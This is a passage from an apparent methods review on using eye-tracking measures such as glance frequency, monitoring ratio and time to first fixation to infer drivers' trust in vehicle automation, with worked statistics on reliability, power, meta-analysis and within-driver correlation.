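Fixations are also harder to define in a moving car than in a laboratory. The case study *Neurobehavioural signatures in race car driving* explains that a driver who follows a spot on the road while moving her head makes both smooth eye movements and quick jumps during what should be a single fixation. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021) report in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* that drivers on bends tend to follow a point on the road for around 0.4 seconds before their gaze jumps to one farther ahead.

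If a driver's eyes follow a moving point at 10 degrees a second for 400 milliseconds, software that allows a fixation to spread over only 1 degree will split the movement into four pieces of 100 milliseconds each. A minimum fixation duration of 80 milliseconds would accept all four, but a minimum of 120 milliseconds would reject them all, as if the driver had not looked at the road. For a large area such as the windshield, it is safer to measure how long the gaze stays inside the area, whether or not the eyes are still.

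### Joining fixations into glances

The ISO standard measures a glance from the moment the gaze moves towards an area to the moment it moves away, so a glance includes the time the eyes take to reach the area. The standard also defines dwell time, which covers only the fixations and eye movements within the area.

The difference is larger for drivers who look up often. Suppose the 0.5 and 2 seconds in the example are dwell times, and each eye movement from the tablet to the road takes 0.1 seconds. Total glance time is then 7.2 seconds for driver A, or 12% of the minute, and 6.3 seconds for driver B, or 10.5%, even though both drivers have the same total dwell time on the road.

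### Handling lost data

A tracker loses the gaze whenever it can't see the pupil. The most common reason is a blink, and ISO considers blinks of up to 300 milliseconds normal. If driver B blinks once during each of her 3 glances at the road and the software treats every gap as the end of a glance, it counts 6 glances instead of 3. Researchers can bridge a gap of up to 300 milliseconds when the gaze is in the same area before and after it. Bridging a longer gap is riskier because the driver has more time to look elsewhere.

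Looking down causes a more serious problem because the upper eyelid follows the eye and may cover part of the pupil. A tracker can therefore lose more data when the driver looks at a tablet than when she looks at the road. Suppose it loses data for 30% of the time that driver A spends looking at the tablet, or 16.2 of 54 seconds. This leaves 43.8 seconds of usable data, including all 6 seconds on the road, so the ratio is 6/43.8, or 13.7%, instead of 10%.

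Dividing by the full minute gives the right answer here only because driver A never looked at the road while the tracker had lost her eyes. Without other evidence, the researcher knows only that the true ratio is between 10%, if she spent none of the missing time looking at the road, and 37%, if she spent all of it looking there. Video of her face can narrow the range.

In a study comparing two tablet positions, the lower one may cause more data loss. Drivers would then seem to monitor the road more in that condition, even if their behaviour had not changed.

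### Choosing the time window

Researchers must also decide which part of the drive to analyse. Nkusi and colleagues used only the periods when the automation was on and, in the last drive, only the data up to the point where the car failed. If they had included manual driving, when people have to watch the road, the drivers would have seemed to monitor the automation more than they did.

Following trust from moment to moment requires short windows, but these may contain too few glances. If the two drivers look up at regular intervals, driver A starts 2 glances in every 10-second window and driver B starts either none or 1. Driver B's measured frequency then jumps between 0 and 6 glances per minute, although her behavior stays the same. A ten-second loss of trust would be hard to detect in her glance counts, even though the tracker recorded every glance.

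### Computing the measures

Let T be the length of the window in seconds, N the number of glances that count as monitoring, and S the total duration of those glances in seconds. In the table, only glances at the road count as monitoring. Each driver begins the minute looking at the tablet and looks up at regular intervals. The car brakes 32 seconds into the minute, and neither driver reacts to the braking.

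| Measure | Formula | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring frequency | 60N/T | 12 per minute | 3 per minute |
| Monitoring ratio | S/T | 10% | 10% |
| Mean glance duration | S/N | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Average gap between glances | (T − S)/N | 4.5 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Longest glance off the road | Longest unbroken time spent looking away from the road | 4.5 seconds | 18 seconds |
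| Time to first fixation on the road | Time of the first fixation minus time of the event | 2.5 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Share of time on the automation's display | Time spent looking at the display, divided by T | 0% | 0% |

Any two of the first three measures determine the third, because the ratio equals the frequency times the mean duration, divided by 60. For driver A, this gives 12 × 0.5/60 = 0.1.

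#### Frequency and ratio

By the monitoring ratio, the two drivers trust the car equally. By the monitoring frequency, driver B trusts it more.

Driver A starts a look every 5 seconds and driver B every 20. If the video and the stakes are the same for both, the checking model implies that driver B expects only a sixteenth as many missed hazards as driver A. But each of driver B's looks lasts four times as long. If she learns more from each look, she may have less reason to look again soon, and the gap in trust may be smaller than the model implies.

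Reporting both measures is worthwhile because they can give different results in real data too. Petersen and colleagues found a difference between conditions in the ratio but not in the frequency.

Papers also use "monitoring frequency" for different measures. Petersen and colleagues counted how many times per second drivers switched between looking at the road and looking elsewhere. If both directions count, driver A's 12 glances involve 24 switches, or 0.4 per second, which is twice her glance rate of 0.2 per second as ISO defines it.

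#### Duration of looks at the road

Mean glance duration is harder to interpret. *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, a flight-simulator study, treats it as a sign of how effectively pilots take in information. A driver may look up briefly because she trusts the car and wants only a quick confirmation, or because she distrusts it and looked up a moment ago. A long look may be a careful check, or she may be gazing at the road because she is bored with the video she is watching.

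Eye movements during a look at the road may not show whether a driver is checking it or only gazing at it. Mole and colleagues had people steer around a simulated track and also ride around it while the simulator drove. When steering, people typically looked at a point the car would reach in 2 seconds. When the simulator drove, the point was about 2.2 seconds ahead, and their eyes followed the road in much the same way. The participants had instructions to be ready to take over, so they may have been checking the road. However, Mole and colleagues also cite research in which movement in a video strongly influenced where viewers looked. Someone who is only gazing at the road may therefore follow it with her eyes just as a careful driver does.

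Ahlström and colleagues recommend classifying glances by their probable purpose. For example, a driver who looks right just before a junction is probably checking for traffic, even if her eyes land on a cyclist who is already leaving. This coding takes time and judgement, so they advise checking that different coders agree. For research on trust, it could help to separate looks that follow a change in the car's behaviour from long looks on an empty, straight road.

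#### Longest glance off the road

A long look away suggests that the driver doesn't feel a need to check. In *How Long Does It Take to Relax?*, Omozik, Yang and colleagues recorded the longest look away in each minute of driving on a real motorway, where a hidden person drove the car to simulate conditional automation. They caution that shorter looks away may show interest in what the car is doing rather than a lack of trust.

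This measure also depends on a single glance, so one gripping scene in a video can determine the result. In one minute of the motorway study, values ranged from 1 to 52 seconds across drivers. Longer windows tend to produce higher values because they offer more chances for an unusually long glance, so researchers should compare only windows of equal length. They should also decide how to treat a glance that continues from one window into the next.

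#### Time to first fixation

Cai and colleagues define time to first fixation as the time from the start of a scene or stimulus until the gaze lands on a given area. After an event such as sudden braking, a driver who trusts the car may take longer to look up at the road. But she may be slow because she is absorbed in a video or didn't notice the braking. If she was already looking at the road, the time is zero, which is little evidence of how much she trusts the car.

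Some drivers never look up, so they have no time to first fixation. Leaving them out may remove the most trusting drivers from the sample. It is better to record their times as longer than the observation window and use a statistical method that allows for such values.

#### Share of time on the automation's display

A driver who often looks at the automation's display may be worried that the system has switched off. Or she may trust the display enough to check it instead of the road. Interesting graphics can also attract looks.

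The display must stay in the same place for the comparison to be fair. Tang and colleagues had drivers monitor the system on a tablet beside the instruments in one condition and on the windshield in another. Drivers would have looked in different places in these conditions even if their trust had not changed.

The same study divided the time drivers spent fixating the instruments by their total fixation time, whereas ISO divides by the length of the period. If a driver fixates a display for 9 seconds of a minute in which her fixations total 45 seconds, her share is 20% by the study's method and 15% by ISO's.

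#### What drivers see without looking

Ahlström and colleagues note that researchers cannot directly measure what drivers in real traffic notice in their peripheral vision. They give the example of a driver who looks over her shoulder and uses peripheral vision to check for an overtaking car. Her eyes may point at the guardrail, so a list of the objects she looked at would include the guardrail but no traffic.

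If driver B's tablet is just below the windshield and driver A's is in her lap, driver B can see much more of the road in her peripheral vision while watching the video, and she may look up less often for that reason alone. Keeping the tablet in the same place for everyone reduces this problem, although people may still differ in how much they notice without looking up.

### What a paper has to report

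*Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)* (Dunn, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) lists twelve items that every eye-tracking study should report. They include the tracker and software version, the sampling rate, the lighting, the calibration, the measurement error, the processing steps and the share of data lost. For example, a tracker that should deliver 250 positions a second but delivers only 225 reliable ones has lost 10% of its data. Researchers should cite the guideline itself rather than the longer paper it builds on, which has been retracted (Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*).

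A more recent review, *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, also recommends that studies report their numerical thresholds, how they handled blinks and missing data, and why they excluded participants.

The twelve items do not include areas of interest, which a reader needs to check any monitoring measure. A paper should show the areas on a picture of the driver's view, give the margins between them and say which areas count as monitoring. It should also define a glance, give the formula and time window for each measure, and report data loss for each condition, because an overall loss of 10% can mean 2% in one condition and 18% in another.

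For the two drivers, a sufficient description of the main measure might read: "We counted glances at the windshield, excluding the mirrors and the instrument cluster, while the automation was on. A glance began when the gaze entered the windshield area, and we counted it only if it lasted more than 120 milliseconds. We bridged gaps of up to 300 milliseconds if the gaze was on the windshield before and after. We divided the number of glances by the minutes of automated driving, including periods of lost data."

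Researchers can publish a file that lists the start, end and target area of every glance, along with the periods of lost data. Others can then recalculate the measures with the instrument cluster counted as road or with a different time window. They need the original gaze positions to test a different minimum fixation duration or move the border of an area.

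## Checking gaze measures against drivers' stated trust

Monitoring frequency and the monitoring ratio describe where a driver looks. To test whether they also reflect trust, researchers compare them with the trust drivers report. If the reasoning behind these measures is right, drivers who report more trust should monitor less.

Researchers often express the result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At −1, monitoring falls in a straight line as trust rises, and at 0 there is no such pattern. Psychologists usually call a correlation of −0.3 medium, but at that strength only about 60% of drivers with above-average trust would monitor less than average.

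### Stated trust as a yardstick

The simplest measure of stated trust is a single rating. At the end of their study, Cai and colleagues asked drivers to rate their trust in the system once, on a scale from 1 to 7. This takes seconds, but the answer depends on how the driver understands the word "trust" and which part of the drive they remember.

When a questionnaire has several items, misreading one of them affects the score less. Petersen and colleagues adapted theirs from Muir and Moray and report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha is higher when people answer the items consistently, and researchers commonly want at least 0.7. A high alpha does not show that the items measure trust, since a set of questions about seat comfort could have one too. To validate a scale, researchers also have to check that its scores change as trust should, for instance by falling when the automation makes mistakes.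 If they later change the wording, that validation may not fully apply.

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If R_s is the reliability of the stated trust and R_g that of the gaze measure, each being the share of variation that is not random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_s × R_g)

Suppose the true correlation is −0.4 and the gaze measure has a reliability of 0.8. Researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about −0.33 if they use a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.86, but about −0.25 if they use a single rating with a reliability of 0.5. A result is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong in fewer than 5% of studies. In a study of 35 drivers, replacing the questionnaire with the single rating would reduce the chance of a significant result from about 50%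 to 31%.

Researchers can recover much of this loss by repeating the question and averaging the answers. If the driver's trust stays the same between ratings, the average of four ratings, each with a reliability of 0.5, has a reliability of 0.8.

#### When to ask

The kind of trust a rating measures depends on when drivers give it. In *A Link Between Trust in Technology and Glance Allocation in On-Road Driving*, Geitner, Sawyer and colleagues had people rate their trust in technology before driving on a highway and entering an address by voice. A rating given beforehand can capture a general tendency to trust, but not the effect of anything that happens on the drive.

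A trust rating given at the end of a drive may depend heavily on the last few minutes. In the final drive of Nkusi and colleagues' first study, trust fell after the car failed to respond to a barrier. Comparing that rating with gaze from the whole drive would pair trust after the failure with gaze from before it. Researchers can't simply correct for this because, as *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) points out, it is not yet fully clear how trust develops and changes while people use a system.

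It is safer to ask drivers about their trust after each stretch of driving and to compare each answer only with gaze from that stretch. In *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, Wang (2018) asked after every driving phase. The question may make drivers wonder whether something is wrong with the car, so researchers may want to exclude gaze data from the first moments of the next stretch.

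#### What agreement can establish

Agreement between gaze and stated trust supports using gaze as a measure of trust, but does not prove that gaze measures it. Harsh braking, for example, makes people look up and can also lower their trust ratings, so the two could agree even if trust had no influence on looking. A driver may also infer her trust from her own behaviour, concluding that she must have trusted the car because she has just watched a film without looking up.

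Disagreement between a gaze measure and drivers' ratings is also hard to interpret, because the ratings may be the weaker measure. *Does Trust Even Matter?* (2025) presents behavioural evidence of a mismatch between people's stated trust and their decisions to use autonomous vehicles. The ratings could still be accurate measures of trust, since reliance depends on more than trust, but a gaze measure that agreed perfectly with them would be just as poor a guide to those decisions.

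Besides checking whether gaze agrees with drivers' stated trust, researchers can test whether gaze changes when they alter something that should affect trust, such as how well the car drives, and whether it stays the same when they alter something that shouldn't, such as how absorbing the video is. Gaze measures have done better on the first test than on the second.

### The studies behind the claim

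The best-known evidence from automated driving is in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (Hergeth and colleagues, 2016). The researchers gave 35 people in a driving simulator a visually demanding task to do while the car drove. People who reported more trust tended to monitor the automation less often during this task. Monitoring also became less frequent as trust increased over the session.

The second result could have another explanation. During a session, people also get used to the simulator and learn the non-driving task, and both could reduce their monitoring. The evidence would be stronger if the people whose trust rose most also reduced their monitoring most. Hergeth and colleagues concluded cautiously that, with further refinement, researchers might be able to infer trust from gaze.

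#### Changing trust with information

In a 2018 study, Körber and colleagues tried to change trust directly. Before a 17-minute motorway drive with simulated conditional automation, they gave some of their 40 participants information designed to raise trust and the others information designed to lower it. This produced a medium difference in stated trust. The group with raised trust spent less time looking at the road or the instrument cluster and more time on the non-driving task. Across participants, higher stated trust was also associated with less time looking at the road and cluster.

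The drive included one critical situation, in which participants had to take over to avoid a collision. Those in the group with raised trust took over 1.15 seconds later on average than those in the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. If each group had 20 people, a difference in collisions this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers decided who received which information. It still does not isolate trust, since people who have just heard about the car's weaknesses may watch the road because they know what to look for.

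According to the abstract, the group with raised trust had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the automation in two other situations, where taking over was optional. This is puzzling, because one would expect people who trust the car more to overrule it less, and this group was slower to take over in the critical situation. The two groups may be swapped in the abstract, so it would be worth checking the odds against the paper's detailed results before citing them.

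#### Good and bad drivers

Wang had one group of participants ride in a simulated car that drove perfectly and another group ride in one that drove poorly. The first group reported more trust, and people who reported more trust monitored less.

Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019) probably describe the same experiment in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*. They report that people with higher stated trust looked less at the road and more at a non-driving task, and that this relationship was strong. Gaze combined with skin conductance, a measure of sweating, predicted stated trust better than either alone. Adding a second measure almost always improves the fit to the data already collected, so the combination needs testing on new drivers.

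A car that drives poorly, for example by drifting towards the edge of the lane, can attract a person's attention regardless of how much they trust it. This can create a correlation between trust and monitoring when people who saw good driving and people who saw poor driving are analysed together. Suppose the group that saw poor driving scores 1.5 standard deviations lower on trust and 1.5 higher on monitoring, but trust and monitoring are unrelated within each group. The correlation across everyone is still −0.36. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the correlation within each group, where everyone has seen the same driving.

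#### Telling drivers about hazards

Petersen and colleagues varied how much the car told its driver. Thirty people each took three drives of about ten minutes while searching for a Q among Os on a touchscreen. The car could not steer around stopped vehicles, so the driver had to take over when one blocked the lane. Drivers earned a point for each completed search, lost 15 if they came too close to a stopped vehicle and lost 25 if they hit one or caused emergency braking. The highest scorers won money, so drivers had a reason to search and a reason to watch the road.

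The car gave no messages in one drive, announced each stopped vehicle in another, and in the third also told the driver whether to take control. The researchers varied the order of the drives.

| | No message | Announcement | Announcement and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (questionnaire score) | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Switches between the road and elsewhere, per minute | 26 | 22 | 22 |
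| Time from the vehicle's appearance to taking control | 9.1 seconds | 8.0 seconds | 9.9 seconds |

Both kinds of message raised trust and reduced the share of time drivers spent looking at the road. The announcement raised trust by roughly 0.4 standard deviations and reduced that share by roughly 0.6, based on the variation between drivers in the drive without messages. Drivers also switched their gaze less often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.41).

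The pattern is consistent with trust reducing monitoring, but the announcements also gave drivers information they would otherwise have had to look for. A driver who previously had to find stopped vehicles herself or lose points could now listen instead, even if she trusted the car no more than before. The researchers compared the averages for each drive but did not report whether the people whose trust rose most also reduced their looking most, which would have been a more direct test.

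How long people waited before taking control is even harder to interpret as a measure of trust. Petersen and colleagues treat a longer wait as a sign of more trust, and people waited longest when the car gave instructions. But the instruction to take control came about 9 seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and people took control after 9.9 seconds on average. Many people may just have been waiting for the instruction.

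### Drivers who looked away and still had doubts

The results of two road tests were the opposite of what researchers expect. In the first, *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues, 2020), 13 people drove a car with a lane-keeping system on a closed track. The drivers took their hands off the wheel and either did nothing else, read a tongue twister aloud from a phone or typed one. After 20 seconds, the car asked them to take over. An observer used video from inside the car to mark when each driver looked up from the phone.

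| | No task | Reading | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of looks at the road | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a look | 0.61 seconds | 0.64 seconds | 0.46 seconds |
| Drivers who said they trusted the system | 11 | 6 | 3 |

The drivers looked at the road least while typing, when the fewest said they trusted the car. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues interpret the drivers' absorption in the phone as a sign of trust, but acknowledge that the questionnaire did not support this. The checking model offers a simpler explanation. Typing raises k, the penalty for looking up, because the driver loses her place, so she looks up less often whatever she thinks of the car. She may also feel more vulnerable with her hands and eyes on the phone, and so give the car a lower rating.

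The figures for the drive without a task are hard to interpret. The researchers write that drivers with nothing else to do kept their eyes on the road, yet 4.8 looks of 0.61 seconds total only about 3 seconds. The comparison between reading and typing avoids this problem.

The researchers report significant differences in the trust counts between all three conditions, but 6 and 3 drivers out of 13 are too close to support this for every pair. A standard chi-squared test on these two counts gives p = 0.22, not the 0.04 in the paper. The test also assumes that different people took part in each condition, whereas the same 13 did all three. With a test that allows for this, only the drop from 11 drivers to 3 is clearly significant. That drop still shows that people who doubt the car can do a task that takes their eyes off the road.

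#### The effect of speed

Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, tested 14 people with eye-tracking glasses. The car steered itself and controlled its speed on a straight, empty track, at either 30 or 50 km/h, with a supervisor in the passenger seat. Participants named the colours of words on a phone, typed a text backwards or felt for screws in a bag of chocolate balls. They rated their trust from 0 to 5.

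| Task | Looks at the road per minute, 30 km/h | 50 km/h | Stated trust, 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Searching the bag | 3 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Naming colours | 15 | 20 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Typing backwards | 12 | 14 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

At the higher speed, people looked up significantly more often from both phone tasks, and each look lasted longer. During the colour-naming task, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose from roughly a fifth to over a third, as estimated by multiplying the average number of looks by their average length. Stated trust did not differ significantly between the two speeds.

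This fits the idea that higher stakes increase monitoring, since a late reaction is more dangerous at 50 km/h. A researcher with only the eye-tracking data could have mistaken the change for a loss of trust. Some of the extra looking may still reflect lower trust, though, because the trust ratings for all three tasks were slightly lower at the higher speed, and a small real drop could easily have gone undetected with 14 people.

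The bag search also shows why monitoring frequency should be interpreted together with the length of each look. People looked at the road only 3 times a minute, which would normally suggest high trust. They made so few looks because they could search by touch and keep their eyes on the road for about 12 seconds at a time. They spent a far larger share of their time watching the road than in the phone tasks, and they also reported more trust.

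Trust fell from no task to typing in both road tests, but the drop is less certain in the second. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues found no significant overall difference in trust between tasks at either speed. Some comparisons between pairs of tasks were significant, but none would remain so after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Both tests compare tasks rather than drivers. They show that when people are doing different tasks, researchers cannot infer differences in trust from differences in gaze. Among people who are all typing, those who are more trusting may still look up less.

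### Trust without a non-driving task

*Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that trust influenced where drivers looked, especially at a tablet. A longer paper from February 2026 has the same four authors, sample size (34 drivers), four driving modes, three gaze measures and statistical methods, so the two almost certainly describe one experiment and should count as one piece of evidence.

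The drivers used a simulated car with conditional automation and had no non-driving task. The tablet was the automation's display, which showed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. It also had a button for handing control to the car or taking it back.

Cai and colleagues used regression to test whether the trust rating predicted how long, how often and how soon drivers looked at each area. They ran separate tests for automated driving, manual driving and the two kinds of transition between them. In each test, they estimated both a straight-line and a curved effect of trust.

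Trust did not significantly predict any measure of looking at the road, in any mode. During automated driving, more trusting drivers looked at the road slightly longer, the opposite of what was expected (p = 0.15). Drivers had no non-driving task and so had little else to look at, which may explain this.

Most of the significant results concern the tablet. During the handover phase, which the researchers describe as the transfer of control from the car to the driver, drivers with higher trust looked at it longer, and the straight-line and curved effects of trust together explained about a third of the variation between drivers. During automated driving, the straight-line effect on looking time was almost zero (0.02) and only the curved effect was significant (0.18, p = 0.027). Together, these effects produce a U shape. Compared with a driver of average trust, the model predicts that a driver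 one standard deviation above average will look 0.20 units longer and a driver one standard deviation below will look 0.16 units longer. The researchers, however, interpret the result as looking time rising with trust.

The researchers also conclude that trusting drivers paid less attention to the speedometer and the central mirror, but trust did not significantly predict any measure for the speedometer. For the mirror, the only significant result was that more trusting drivers took longer to first look at it during automated driving.

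The number of tests is a further reason for caution. The paper's tables contain 78 estimates of the effect of trust, and 8 are significant. If trust had no effect, about 4 would be significant by chance. The researchers report no correction for the number of tests, and none of the 8 results would remain significant under the strictest common correction. Some of the tablet results may be real, particularly those for the handover, but they need repeating with a gaze measure chosen beforehand.

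Looking at the tablet is also hard to interpret. The researchers treat it partly as a secondary task, so more looking fits higher trust. But the tablet shows what the automation is doing, so looking at it can equally count as monitoring, in which case the same result would contradict the expected link.

### How to read a split among 22 articles

In 2025, Lee and Gutzwiller reviewed 22 articles on trust and eye tracking. About half reported a significant negative relationship between trust and monitoring, and about half found none. Lee and Gutzwiller concluded that the link is unreliable.

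Counting significant results can make a real link look unreliable, because small studies often miss one. Suppose that the true correlation is −0.3 and that each study tests 35 people, as Hergeth and colleagues did. Statisticians calculate the chance of a significant result by first converting the correlation r to a scale on which estimates vary in a regular way:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

On this scale, −0.3 becomes about −0.31. Estimates from studies of n people vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.177 for 35 people. A significant estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero, so it must be −0.346 or lower, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.33. The true value falls just short of this threshold, and only about 42% of studies will produce an estimate beyond it, a percentage known as the study's statistical power.

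| People in the study | True correlation −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 35 | 21% | 42% | 87% |
| 85 | 45% | 80% | Over 99% |

If all 22 articles had a statistical power of 42%, about 9 should report a significant link. The number would usually vary between 5 and 14 by chance, so 11 would be unsurprising. The split is therefore what we would expect if a modest link were present in every study.

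If gaze and stated trust were unrelated, a study would find a significant negative correlation only 2.5% of the time, and 22 studies would produce about 0.5 such results on average. For 11 to appear by chance, researchers would have had to run around 440 studies and leave most of them unpublished. Significant positive correlations should also be as common as negative ones, but the split that Lee and Gutzwiller report allows for few, if any.

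Researchers can also produce false results by testing several gaze measures and emphasizing whichever one correlates with trust. With five unrelated measures, the chance of finding at least one significant negative correlation by chance alone rises to about 12%, or 2 or 3 articles out of 22. Flexible analysis and unpublished failures could together explain some of the positive articles, but explaining all of them would require a great deal of both.

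The results could also be explained by a strong link in some tasks and none in others, rather than a modest link in all of them. If the true correlation were −0.6 in half the studies and zero in the other half, then with 35 people each, almost every study in the first half would find the link and almost none in the second half would, again giving about 11 out of 22. The link plausibly varies by task, because a driver with a video to watch can look away from the road freely, while one with nothing else to do has less reason to look away and one with a gaze alarm has less freedom to.

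The correlations in the non-significant studies could help distinguish these explanations. If the true value is −0.3 everywhere, the correlations in those studies should average about −0.19. If the link is absent in their tasks, the average should be about zero. Counting significant results discards this information, because in a study of 35 people a correlation of −0.34 is significant but one of −0.32 is not.

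The significant results are also misleading, because they tend to exaggerate the correlation. With 35 people, a negative correlation must be at least as strong as −0.33 to be significant. If the true value is −0.3, an accurate estimate would not be significant, and the estimates that are significant average about −0.44. A researcher who planned a new study from the published significant results would expect too strong a link and recruit too few people. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3 requires about 85 people.

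These figures apply to a simple correlation across people. Studies that compare the same people in several conditions, such as Petersen and colleagues' study, can have more statistical power with the same number of participants. The 22 articles also used different designs and sample sizes, so 42% is only an illustration of their power.

### What a pooled estimate would need

A meta-analysis combines the size of the link in every study instead of counting how many were significant. Sato and colleagues have carried out one on trust and attention to automation. In the simplest version, the analyst converts each correlation to z and gives it a weight of n − 3, so that larger studies count for more:

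pooled z = Σ(nᵢ − 3)zᵢ / Σ(nᵢ − 3)

She then converts the result back to a correlation. Pooling studies makes the estimate much more precise. A correlation of −0.3 from a single study of 35 people has a 95% confidence interval of −0.58 to +0.04. If 22 such studies average −0.3 and share the same true correlation, the interval narrows to −0.37 to −0.23.

To estimate how closely gaze measures track drivers' stated trust across studies, an analyst needs a correlation and a sample size from every study, including those that found no significant relationship. If a paper states only that the relationship was not significant, the analyst has to ask its authors for the correlation. Leaving the study out would overstate the relationship, and entering zero would probably understate it.

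She can recover some correlations from other statistics. For example, a regression coefficient's t value and degrees of freedom give r = t/√(t² + df). Cai and colleagues report t = 1.49 for time on the road during automated driving. With about 31 degrees of freedom, the correlation is roughly +0.26. This value applies to drivers near the average level of trust, because the regression also allows for a curve.

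Each group of people should enter the calculation only once. Otherwise, the two papers by Cai and colleagues would count the same 34 drivers twice, and Wang's thesis and the article by Walker and colleagues might also count a shared group twice. When a study reports several gaze measures, the analyst should set a rule for choosing among them before seeing the results. In Petersen and colleagues' data, for example, the monitoring ratio would support the link between gaze and trust more strongly than the switching rate.

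A researcher comparing studies has to decide which kinds of looking count as monitoring. If one study counts looks at the automation's display and another does not, their correlations measure different things. She also has to keep correlations across people separate from changes within a person and from differences between experimental conditions.

The true correlation may also vary between tasks. A random-effects meta-analysis estimates this variation as well as the average. Suppose the average is −0.3 and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the z scale. The correlation would then lie between −0.60 and +0.08 in most tasks, so even an accurate average of the literature would be a poor guide to the next study's result. The analyst could record whether people in each study had a non-driving task, whether they were free to look away and what they stood to lose, and test whether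 these features explain the variation. With only 22 articles, she could examine only one or two features at a time.

A precise estimate would establish whether the link exists on average, but assessing an individual driver's trust would require a stronger link than that. With a correlation of −0.3, a system that used a driver's monitoring to classify her trust as above or below average would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To be right 80% of the time, it would need a correlation of about −0.81.

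## Differences between drivers and changes within one driver

Most of the correlations discussed so far compare different drivers, and show that those who trust the car more tend to look at the road less. Tracking one person's trust through a drive relies on a different claim, that a driver looks at the road less when her own trust rises. Hergeth and colleagues reported some evidence for both claims, but either can be true without the other, so researchers have to test them with separate statistics.

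### Three drivers rated twice

Suppose three drivers rate their trust from 1 to 7 on two occasions, while an eye tracker counts how often they check the road.

| Driver | Trust, first and second rating | Checks per minute, first and second occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, then 4 | 6, then 4 |
| Beth | 4, then 5 | 10, then 8 |
| Carla | 5, then 6 | 14, then 12 |

As each driver's trust rises by one point, she makes two fewer checks per minute. Yet an ordinary correlation across all six pairs of numbers is about +0.66, as if people checked more when they trusted the car more.

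The correlation depends on how far each trust rating t and each checking rate c lies from its overall average:

r = Σ(t − t̄)(c − c̄) / √(Σ(t − t̄)² × Σ(c − c̄)²) = 13/√(5.5 × 70) ≈ 0.66

The 13 in the numerator is the sum of two parts. Differences between the drivers' averages contribute +16, because Carla trusts and checks more than Beth, who trusts and checks more than Ana. Changes within each driver contribute −3. The correlation is +1 between the drivers' averages and −1 within each driver, so the pooled correlation describes neither relationship.

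This could easily happen if Carla is a cautious person who looks around a lot in any car, and who read about this one before she agreed to ride in it. The opposite case would mislead a researcher just as badly. If anxious people trust less and look around more, trust and checking will correlate negatively across drivers, even if no driver's gaze changes when her trust does.

Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, show a similar reversal in real data. Eleven people did a visual search task in four blocks of 288 trials. People who took longer on average tended to be more accurate (r = +0.59, p = 0.06), but each person tended to be less accurate in their slower blocks (r = −0.41). Treating the 44 blocks as 44 different people gives r = +0.38 with p = 0.01, which looks like the firmest of the three results but is meaningless. Bakdash and Marusich interpret the −0.41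 as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but in a trade-off the slower blocks would be more accurate.

### Comparing each driver with herself

#### Personal baselines

The simplest remedy is to record each driver under standard conditions and measure later changes from that baseline. On this basis, Ana, Beth and Carla each gain one point of trust and make two fewer checks.

If researchers express the change as a percentage instead, the three drivers differ. Ana's checks fall by 33%, Beth's by 20% and Carla's by 14%. Percentages fit the checking model better, because the frequency of checks in that model varies with the square root of the rate of missed hazards the driver expects. If nothing else changed, Ana's expected rate fell by 56% and Carla's by 27%. A researcher should choose between differences and percentages before looking at the data.

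Mole and colleagues found that gaze was similar in manual and automated driving, which supports using manual driving as the baseline for studying where on the road a person looks. In some of their automated trials, the simulator replayed the person's own steering, so she saw the car take the same path twice. For studying how often she looks up from a video, the baseline should be an earlier stretch of automated driving with the same kind of video, because she can't watch one while steering.

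Subtracting a baseline also has a price. If a gaze measure has a reliability R on each occasion, and drivers' scores on the two occasions correlate at r, the reliability of the change is

(R − r)/(1 − r)

assuming that scores vary equally on both occasions. With R = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the change has a reliability of only 0.5. Subtraction removes the stable differences between drivers, which the tracker measured well, and leaves the random error from both recordings. A measure that ranks drivers well may therefore be poor at detecting changes. A short baseline adds a further problem, because a driver who happened to look up unusually often during it will seem to relax afterwards.

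#### Repeated-measures correlation

When drivers give several ratings, a repeated-measures correlation uses all of them. It fits a line for each driver, and the lines have the same slope but different heights. In effect, the researcher subtracts each driver's average trust and checking from her scores and correlates what is left. For Ana, Beth and Carla, the correlation is −1.

Bakdash and Marusich give the degrees of freedom for a within-driver correlation as N(k − 1) − 1, for N drivers with k ratings each. More degrees of freedom make a correlation easier to detect. With 28 drivers and four ratings each, there are 83, the same as for an ordinary correlation across 85 drivers. A study of 28 drivers could therefore have an 80% chance of detecting a within-driver correlation of −0.3. The gain is smaller if the ratings come close together, because whatever distorts one rating probably distorts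 the next.

The method assumes that gaze changes with trust at the same rate in every driver. If half the drivers check less when their trust rises and the other half check more, the correlation will be near zero, just as it would be if nobody's gaze changed with trust. Plotting each driver's data separately shows which has happened.

#### Mixed models

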